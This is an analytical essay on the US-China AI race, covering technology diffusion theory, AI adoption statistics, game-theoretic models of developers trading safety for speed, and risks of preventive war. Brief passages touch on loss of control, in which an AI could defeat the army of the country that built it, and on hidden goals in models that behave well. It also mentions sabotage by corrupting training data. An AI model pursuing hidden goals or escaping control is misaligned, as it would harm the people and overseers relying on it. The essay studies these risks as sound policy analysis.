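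The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates fit this story, though not perfectly. American output per person rose from 77% of Britain's in 1870 to 108% in 1913. Germany, despite its strength in chemistry, was still at 74% in 1913, but it had risen from 58%, so it was also gaining on Britain, only more slowly than the United States. The American economy as a whole went from slightly smaller than Britain's to 2.3 times as large, and about 60% of that shift came from faster population growth. Adoption of machine tools can explain only some of the remaining 40%, since America also had a huge home market and cheap raw materials. Ding claims only a partial explanation, and he told the think tank ECIPE (2025) that his theory doesn't fully explain why Britain became a great power either.

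An objection in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, is also based on population. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which Ding attributes to computers spreading more widely through the American economy. The reviewer David Kang thinks instead that Japan was too small, and later too complacent to reform. China has four times America's population, so it could match American output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He adds that Japan came closer than Kang allows, with an economy that reached 71% of the size of America's, compared with about 65% for China's now.

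Another reviewer, Daniel Drezner, objects that people can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Ding points to attempts to spot them early, for example by counting how many kinds of patent mention a technology. His answer is weaker to Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who ask how to tell in advance which institutions will make adoption succeed. Ding concedes that these institutions have ranged from night lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, and that he doesn't specify what an effective one looks like. This makes the theory hard to test on an ongoing race.

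### Which country's firms use AI more

Ding expects the United States to do better than China at adopting AI, because American computer scientists and engineers work in a wider range of industries. The surveys can't yet show whether he is right.

Even within the United States, estimates of the share of firms using AI differ by a factor of about four. The Census Bureau found that 19.8% of firms were using AI in early May 2026, including 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, which asked senior executives in four countries the same questions, reports that 78% of American firms were already using AI the previous winter. The Census covers many very small firms, which use AI less, and the executives in the NBER survey may have counted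 any use of a chatbot by anyone in the company.

China's industry minister said in March that more than 30% of manufacturers used AI. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) shows that he meant manufacturers with a turnover of at least 20 million yuan, or about $2.9 million. CGTN's *Value of China's AI industry hit 1.2 tln yuan in 2025* (2026) omitted the threshold and so applied the figure to all manufacturers. In July his ministry again gave a figure of over 30%, but for "major large and medium-sized enterprises", according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Both the March and July figures leave out the smallest firms, so neither is comparable with American Census figures.

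Consultants' surveys of China are no better for this purpose. The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) draws on just over 100 executives, 44% of them from firms with more than 5,000 employees. Accenture found that 88% of Chinese firms that ran AI pilots last year had moved beyond trials, up from 46% a year earlier, but few had gained much financially (Zhang, 2026, *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive*).

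An older survey did use the same questions in both countries. Technology Record's *China leads generative AI adoption while USA tops implementation* reports that 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, but only 19% of the Chinese organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 24% of the American ones. That pattern would fit Ding's argument, which emphasises how thoroughly firms change their work, but a five-point difference in one survey of decision-makers is weak evidence.

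Journalists' impressions also conflict. In February, The Wire China (2026) wrote that adoption was significantly lower in China than in the United States, but in May, Fortune (2026) described China as a testing ground for mass use. The Next Web reports that Stanford's AI Index ranks the United States only 24th in the world, with 28.3% of its population using generative AI.

### AI Plus, robots and open models

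China's government has made AI adoption a national programme. In August 2025 the State Council published *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative*, usually called AI Plus, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan sets targets for "smart terminals" and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, and for a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. A later manufacturing plan, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 industrial agents and 500 exemplary uses by 2027.

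Officials could meet such targets without making anyone more productive. Smart terminals include phones, so the penetration rate will rise as people replace their old phones. Victor Seow, the historian among Ding's reviewers, warns that states tend to overstate how well a technology has been adopted, and a numerical target gives local officials a reason to do so.

China's clearest advantage is in factories. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in the latest year that Stanford's AI Index covers, compared with 34,200 in the United States. That is nearly nine times as many, but only about twice as many per person, and China has far more factory workers. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements, which doesn't require a frontier model. More flexible robots are still unreliable, succeeding in 89.4% of simulated tasks but only 12% of real household tasks, according to the same index.

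The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open-weight models let China put AI into factories, logistics and robots, which then produce real-world data. If that data improves the next models, adoption would also help China at the frontier, at least in robotics.

The use of Chinese models abroad is harder to interpret. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. That is more than one for every person on Earth, so many of them must come from software fetching the same files repeatedly. A better indication is Chan's finding that developers on Hugging Face now build more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. This gives Chinese developers influence, but in Ding's theory the productivity gain goes to the country that uses the technology, so the United States benefits when Airbnb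 runs its customer service on Qwen.

### The armed forces

*Engines of Power* (2021), by Ding and Allan Dafoe, extends the theory to war. Using electricity as its example, it argues that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly but slowly, and favour those that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

Public evidence on current military use of AI is poor. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and that December it offered Google's Gemini to about three million staff. Reuters found Chinese military procurement notices that named DeepSeek's models. But this evidence doesn't show how many units use AI or whether they fight better with it, so it can't establish which side is ahead.

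### What Beijing is aiming at

Chan told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. AI Plus supports this claim, since its targets are for AI use. Spending levels also support it. Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025, which a government desperate to reach AGI first would be very unlikely to do.

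Some evidence suggests that China's ambitions go beyond spreading AI through its economy. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, and the Politburo didn't say which it meant. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post says that AI Plus stops short of pursuing AGI, but that its emphasis on foundational capabilities suggests wider ambitions. ABC News reports that China's leaders also want faster AI development, although they say the risks need controlling.

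Some Chinese developers are much more explicit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews that the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that AGI was certain to arrive and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Both men may be exaggerating, since such talk attracts investors and talented staff. But American developers have the same motive, and most people in Washington take their talk of superintelligence seriously.

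Some Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence, but the Chinese state has mostly asked them for something else. Beijing does treat chipmaking as a race. Chan describes that effort as "Manhattan Project-like", with government support for nearly every part of the supply chain. There is no public evidence of a comparable project for AGI. A secret one is possible, but a large one would need many advanced chips, which Chinese developers are short of. Beijing probably isn't racing to superintelligence now, but it could start quickly because the companies, researchers and data centres it would need already exist. The clearest warning sign would be an order to pool the country's best chips in one project.

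### When a short lead would outweigh adoption

Ding's theory is based on technologies that took decades to deliver their benefits. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), another paper he wrote with Dafoe, predicts that AI will also take decades if it follows the pattern of earlier technologies. Whether AI follows that pattern depends largely on how fast the models become more useful.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that 30% of American firms use the newest American models, that Chinese firms use models seven months behind, and that a country's gain is the share of firms using AI multiplied by the average gain per firm. China would then need wider adoption to get the same relative gain:

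| Time for the gain per firm to double | Share of Chinese firms that would have to use AI |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 37% |
| 12 months | 45% |
| 6 months | 67% |
| 4 months | 101% |

A moderately better adoption programme makes up for a seven-month lag if the gain doubles every two years, but no programme can if the gain doubles every four months. The length of task models can handle has been doubling about every four months, but firms' gains have not grown that fast. The executives in NBER's survey reported only small effects on productivity so far. Most firms also take longer than seven months to change how they work, so the model's age matters less than it does in the table.

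Ding's theory applies less to uses of AI that don't need wide adoption. If AI automates AI research, a few companies with enough chips could make rapid progress while the rest of the economy went on as before. A military breakthrough might similarly need only one agency and one data centre. In 1945, nuclear weapons gave the United States an enormous advantage without nuclear technology spreading through its economy. People who expect either development within a few years have good reason to care more about the frontier than Ding does.

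Wei and Solingen raise a different possibility, that AI might drive its own adoption by replacing workers. A firm that could hire AI agents to install and adapt its software would need fewer engineers. America's broad base of engineering talent would then matter less, and adoption would depend more on having enough chips to run the agents, which is also an American strength. But a hospital would still need permission to use the agents, and a factory would still have to buy new machines.

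Even if AI progress were very fast, adoption might become important again once progress slowed and the follower caught up, unless the leader had already used its advantage to prevent the follower from catching up. If the follower did catch up, the two countries would spend decades putting much the same technology to use.

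## How racing affects the care developers take

If adoption matters more than invention, a few months' lead at the frontier makes little difference, but developers who believe it is decisive may still take dangerous risks to get it. Economists and political scientists have built several models of how much safety a developer would give up to win. In all of them rivalry can make developers less careful, but the models differ on whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

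### A model of cutting corners

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

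A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the largest risk of disaster that a team would accept to win rather than let a rival succeed safely. Rendall and colleagues think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind, which corresponds to an enmity of at least 0.1.

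Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it stays behind, its payoff is s(1 − e). The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake, so it stops where the two payoffs are equal:

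s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e

Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader takes full precautions whenever its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader tried to raise its safety to 0.5, the second team could overtake with a safety of almost 0.3. That would be worth nearly 0.3 to it, compared with 0.25 for staying behind, so it would cut corners and win. The formula gives these chances of disaster for other cases:

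| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this model, a larger lead is safer than a close race, which supports the case for staying well ahead. A lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by abandoning every precaution, so the lead needed for safety depends on how much time that would save. If it would save a year, a six-month lead counts as 0.5. Nobody has measured how much time precautions take.

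The formula also implies that a company with a very small lead will take almost no precautions, which is implausible. In June 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.3 points apart on Epoch AI's index, yet both companies test their models and restrict what they can be used for. One likely reason is that such a small lead does not decide who wins a real race.

### What rivals know about each other

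Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. Putting numbers into their formulas gives the overall chance of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
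|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team without this information has to choose one level of safety for every situation, whereas a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, cuts corners. On this account, organisations that publish rankings of AI models could be making the race more dangerous.

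Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, question the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, luck also plays a part. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 60% of the time if m is 4, 73% if m is 10, and almost always if m is 100. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

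Luck makes an even race much less dangerous. Suppose two equally capable states know they are equal and both choose safety s. If one state cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by mx/4, and each extra win is worth s·e. But the cut also raises the risk by x in the half of cases where that state would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = 2/(m·e). With an enmity e of 0.5, both states take full precautions if m is 4 or less. Their safety falls to 0.4 if m is 10 and to 0.04 if m is 100.

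When states learn how their capabilities compare, they compete less if they are far apart but cut their precautions if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect usually outweighs the second, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. They cite Albert Einstein, who said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would not succeed in building one.

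The frontier AI race has not looked highly decisive so far, since the lead keeps changing hands and no one has won for good. It could become decisive if a developer's AI began improving itself so quickly that a small lead became unbeatable. Developers decide how careful to be based on how decisive they think the race is, whether or not they are right.

Secrecy about capabilities also makes it harder for developers to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can see their rivals' internal AI systems only after a delay. A longer delay makes breaking an agreement more tempting, because the firm that breaks it can get further before its rivals respond. Giving inspectors confidential access would shorten the delay.

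### The laggard's gamble

The danger described so far comes from leaders who are too close to their rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, shows when it comes instead from followers who are too far behind. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. Deploying a more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. A state that has learned more can deploy an equally powerful version more safely.

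In one example, a follower that deploys its best version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster with each attempt. If it catches up before deploying, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% risk. Whether it waits to catch up depends on what it stands to lose.

A simplified version of the follower's choice shows why. Suppose the follower is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has an 11% chance of disaster, a 39% chance of winning and a 50% chance of achieving nothing, in which case the leader wins. On the scale used above, waiting is worth 1 − e and deploying is worth 0.39 + 0.5(1 − e), so deploying is better if enmity is above 0.22. If the chance of winning were only 9%, with the same risk of disaster, enmity would have to be above 0.55.

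The effect of a lead therefore depends on the follower. If enmity is moderate or the follower's technology is weak, the follower waits, and the risk rises once it catches up. If enmity is high and the follower is capable, the follower gambles, and the risk falls once it catches up. Stafford and colleagues conclude that outsiders might make such a race safer by helping the follower or helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better than either.

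A somewhat longer US lead isn't necessarily safer than a short one. Chinese developers are close enough that they might try to catch up by taking less care, and export controls that slow them without putting them out of contention could leave them in that position. But taking that risk makes sense only for a government that thinks losing would be terrible. Beijing's plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy, which suggests that it doesn't yet see losing the race at the frontier that way.

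In the same model, safety research can backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if the risk of disaster is below about 17% for each attempt. If the risk is above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one of them is ahead, and they use only a weaker, safer version if they draw level. A discovery that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would thus make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would deploy sooner and choose more powerful versions. Further improvements would then reduce the danger. Safety research is less likely to backfire when enmity is high, because the states would already be deploying their riskiest versions.

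### More developers, more compute

American AI companies are racing each other as well as China. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster and a disaster becomes more likely.

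With enough competitors, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. This can be rational, as an invented example shows. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 2, and that if it works, the winner gains 1 and the others gain nothing. The winner can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, while a firm that loses the race can expect −0.4 × 2 = −0.8. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, each would rather win the race. Bueno de Mesquita suggests in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that this could explain why some companies call for rules that would bind them, since common limits reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals.

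The effect of compute also depends on the number of firms. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. With few competitors, they can also make it safer because firms can do more safety work, but with many competitors they make it more dangerous. This doesn't apply directly to export controls, which reduce only one side's compute. But it weakens the assumption that less compute always means less risk, since a developer short of chips has to take chips for safety research from other work.

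A single firm can make the race safer by credibly committing to go slower and invest more in safety, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect. But even a company with no rivals would have reasons to rush. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of competition from two others: firms value earlier profits more than later ones, and much of the harm from a disaster falls on other people.

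### A race between strangers

These models describe what a calculating player would do, and real people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

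A winner who had made Unsafe moves could lose all the points earned in the race. The risk was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each with the 10% maximum, but only 27 with the 60% maximum and 7 with the 90% maximum. Even with the 90% maximum, the temptation to play Unsafe was strong, because one Unsafe move in a nine-round race was enough to beat an opponent who always played Safe and carried a 10% risk of losing everything.

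Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that their general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. In the main analysis of 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The rate was 64% in the 10% group, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the difference may not be due to the risk alone.

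The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. If a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by 1.8 to 1.9, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. This was the clearest result, but the estimate was less than half as large and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had originally planned, which allows for differences between pairs.

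The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player was more likely to choose Unsafe the further behind they were. This result was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113), which left out players' first moves. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate changed sign, so players who were ahead took more risks. The claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is stronger than these data support.

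The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. And players who took risks endangered only themselves, whereas a disaster with advanced AI could harm everyone. The data do suggest that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, as competing companies might. AI systems may respond differently. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play the same game and found that they followed more extreme strategies than people did.

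### What developers have done

The clearest sign of competitive pressure on a real developer is a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the original policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

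That is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts, which is that developers are more cautious when they are far ahead than when the race is close. It also means the condition for a pause will rarely be met, because American developers usually lead one another by only weeks.

A defender of the change could argue that a pause by one company achieves little if less careful rivals carry on, and that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would break. The new version also requires public reports on risks. Still, the rewrite shows that competition changed what a company founded mainly for safety was willing to promise. It doesn't show that Anthropic tested any model less carefully, and several developers, including Anthropic, paused some of their work later in 2026.

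OpenAI had made a similar allowance earlier, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Like the players in the experiment, the company would adjust its caution to its rivals' behaviour.

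There is less evidence about whether developers cut back on testing when rivals are close. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, while GPT-4's testers had months. The newspaper's anonymous sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, so less time may not mean less care. The argument about racing needs more public evidence of this kind.

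Chinese developers, as followers in the race, do not all behave recklessly. DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker than American ones in CAISI's test, but Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities before release, even though that could make them less competitive. Beijing was proposing export controls at the time, so regulation may explain their caution better than their position in the race does.

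### When competition rewards safety

All of these models assume that safety work slows development or makes AI less powerful, but some safety work makes AI more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used people's ratings of answers to train OpenAI's language models to do what users asked. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so a developer that skipped this work would have had a worse product.

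Armstrong and colleagues' model can easily include this effect. If safety work makes up for half the speed it takes away, the leader's safety doubles. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If safety work did not slow developers at all, safety and speed would no longer conflict.

Competition can also spread good practice. Within about eight months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own safety frameworks. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of imitation, which it called a "race to the top". Companies also have to consider their reputation and, as Sacks pointed out, liability.

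These incentives work best for failures that customers can see. A business will soon stop paying for a model that ignores instructions or invents facts. It has a much harder time telling whether a developer has checked for hidden goals in a model that behaves well in normal use. It also has little reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people. Lawsuits are no help after a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the company. Competition is therefore likely to make AI more reliable in everyday use while giving developers too little reason to guard against loss of control.

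## How a lead can provoke a rival

Even a leader that took every precaution against losing control of its AI could face disaster if its rival attacked to stop it. Rendall and colleagues list war as one of three dangers of a race to superintelligence, along with losing the race and losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman go further, arguing that the usual reason for racing also gives the rival a reason to attack.

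### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman take two premises from people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. One is that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman ask what would follow if both premises were true, without defending either.

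China would then see an American project close to success as a threat to its existence. It would have to act before the Americans finished, since the scenario assumes that nothing it did afterwards would work. It might hit data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, betting that Washington would accept a limited war rather than start a nuclear one. It could also try to keep pace by stealing the model and copying the project, but this would work only if American security were poor. Otherwise, force would be its only option.

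Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid provoking China, none of them attractive. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have little reason to hurry. The United States might try to keep the project secret, but this would be difficult because satellites could see the data centres, and the project would use a lot of electricity and employ many known researchers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

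If a lead in AI could give a country a decisive advantage, loss of control would also be more dangerous, because an AI that could defeat any army could defeat the army of the country that built it. Loss of control would be more likely too, because a lead can be decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to respond, and developers would then have little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

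Without this premise, China has no reason to attack, and the United States loses its main reason to race. Loss of control becomes more likely only if AI really does improve that fast, but Chinese leaders could start a war just because they believe it will, even if AI would never have given the United States the advantage they feared.

The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. Katzke and Futerman say that American policy mostly aims at a general technological advantage, which does not have to involve a race to superintelligence. They argue against a Manhattan Project for AI, and their argument gives little reason to oppose staying a few months ahead.

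### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A lead can't be decisive against China unless it overcomes China's nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this by finding an enemy's weapons with sensors and disabling them with billions of tiny drones. According to Lawfare, the winner could then dictate terms to the rest of the world. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, also think the stakes of the competition depend on whether nuclear deterrence lasts.

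James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to last, for reasons he gives in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A disarming attack would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a city. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

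Fearon's best example is North Korea. Its economy is tiny, and the United States has thousands more warheads, yet nuclear weapons make North Korea quite safe from invasion. Even if AI made a country much richer and its army much better, that country couldn't safely invade a nuclear state. Fearon concludes that the chance of a decisive advantage is too small to justify an intensive race or a preventive attack.

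Rendall and colleagues answer that people trying to predict whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas trying to predict how humans could defeat them. That is a good reason not to rule out the possibility, but it doesn't make it likely.

A more practical worry is that China might not be able to protect its weapons during a six-month American lead, because new submarines take years to build. But the United States would need time as well. Fearon notes that even after someone designs a brilliant weapon, factories have to build it and soldiers have to train with it before an army can use it. A lead of six or seven months would probably run out before then. A cyberattack wouldn't require factories, but Fearon expects that it would disable an enemy's command systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons themselves.

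Short leads are therefore unlikely to be decisive unless AI also speeds up manufacturing enormously. That should reassure both countries, but only if their leaders know it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that a country may attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

### Why a promise may not prevent war

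The security dilemma is one problem that could turn a rival's fear into war. A model that finds flaws in software can protect a country's networks or break into its rival's, so the rival can't tell from the model alone which use the country intends. Better information about intentions would help.

The other is a commitment problem, which remains even if each country knows exactly what the other wants today. Suppose they evenly split something worth 100 points. In a war now, each would have an even chance of taking everything, but each would lose 20 points by fighting. War is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 points to either side, so both prefer the 50 points they have in peace.

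Now suppose the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage, after which it could leave the follower with only 10 points. The follower would do better to attack at once and get 30. To prevent this, the leader could promise the follower 40 points for ever and keep 60, which both would prefer to war. But once the leader had the advantage, nothing would force it to keep the promise. Even if it handed over territory or money in advance, it could later take them back.

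Katzke and Futerman treat the decisive advantage as certain, whereas a real government would have to guess. Let p be the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage and uses it. Suppose also that the follower can race, which costs it 5 points and halves that chance. Its three options are then worth:

- waiting: 50 − 40p
- racing: 45 − 20p
- attacking: 30

| Chance that the leader gains and uses a decisive advantage | Waiting | Racing | Attacking |
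|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 43 | 30 |
| 50% | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| 90% | 14 | 27 | 30 |

The follower should race if the chance is between 25% and 75%, and attack only if it is above 75%. War would be much worse for a government than racing, so it can be worried enough to race but not enough to start a war. *The Manhattan Trap* does not account for this case.

Nuclear weapons widen that gap. If an attack carried a 5% chance of a nuclear war in which the follower would lose another 200 points, attacking would be worth only 20 points. Racing would then be better even if the follower were certain that the leader was about to gain the advantage. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) shows more generally that a declining power attacks to prevent the shift unless war would harm it enough. But if the follower were so far behind that racing was hopeless, it could only attack or wait, and it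 would still attack if the chance that the leader was about to gain the advantage were above 75%.

History fits this pattern. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons.

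Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who were behind in AI regularly went to war. The arrival of transformative AI was a premise of the game, so the results can't show whether real governments would be sure enough of it to fight.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China would go to war over AI, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry that an AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chip supply, into a war.

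### Deterrence by sabotage

A country can slow its rival without starting a war. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, want to use this possibility to create a stable standoff. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction.

One argument is that if any state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project. They would have a reason to do so whether they expected the state to control its AI or lose control of it, because either outcome could threaten their survival. They would start with spying, then turn to covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb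 the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A state that expected this response would not try for a monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that superpowers are already in this situation, because AI projects are so hard to defend. A data centre above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. One deep underground could take three to five times as long to build and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, the proposal calls on states to:

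- make clear in advance how they would respond to a threatening project
- build large data centres far from cities
- agree not to fortify them
- allow inspections, so that rivals don't attack data centres that only serve ordinary customers.

The proposal lacks a clear red line. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves through a long series of updates, and the same data centre can both train a dangerous model and serve ordinary customers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that outsiders can tell from visible signs alone what a country is using its computing power for. Inspections could help, but states that accepted thorough inspections could also use them to verify an agreement on limits. The threat of sabotage would be more convincing as a way to help enforce that agreement. Brundage stresses that punishing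 a breach of clear safety standards differs from attacking when no standards exist.

Covert sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because a developer that doesn't know it was attacked won't fear the next attack. Hendrycks and colleagues like covert sabotage partly because training is so unpredictable that a developer may mistake an attack for an ordinary fault. Mueller notes that the same secrecy makes it hard to deter saboteurs with threats of retaliation, because the victim may not know who was responsible.

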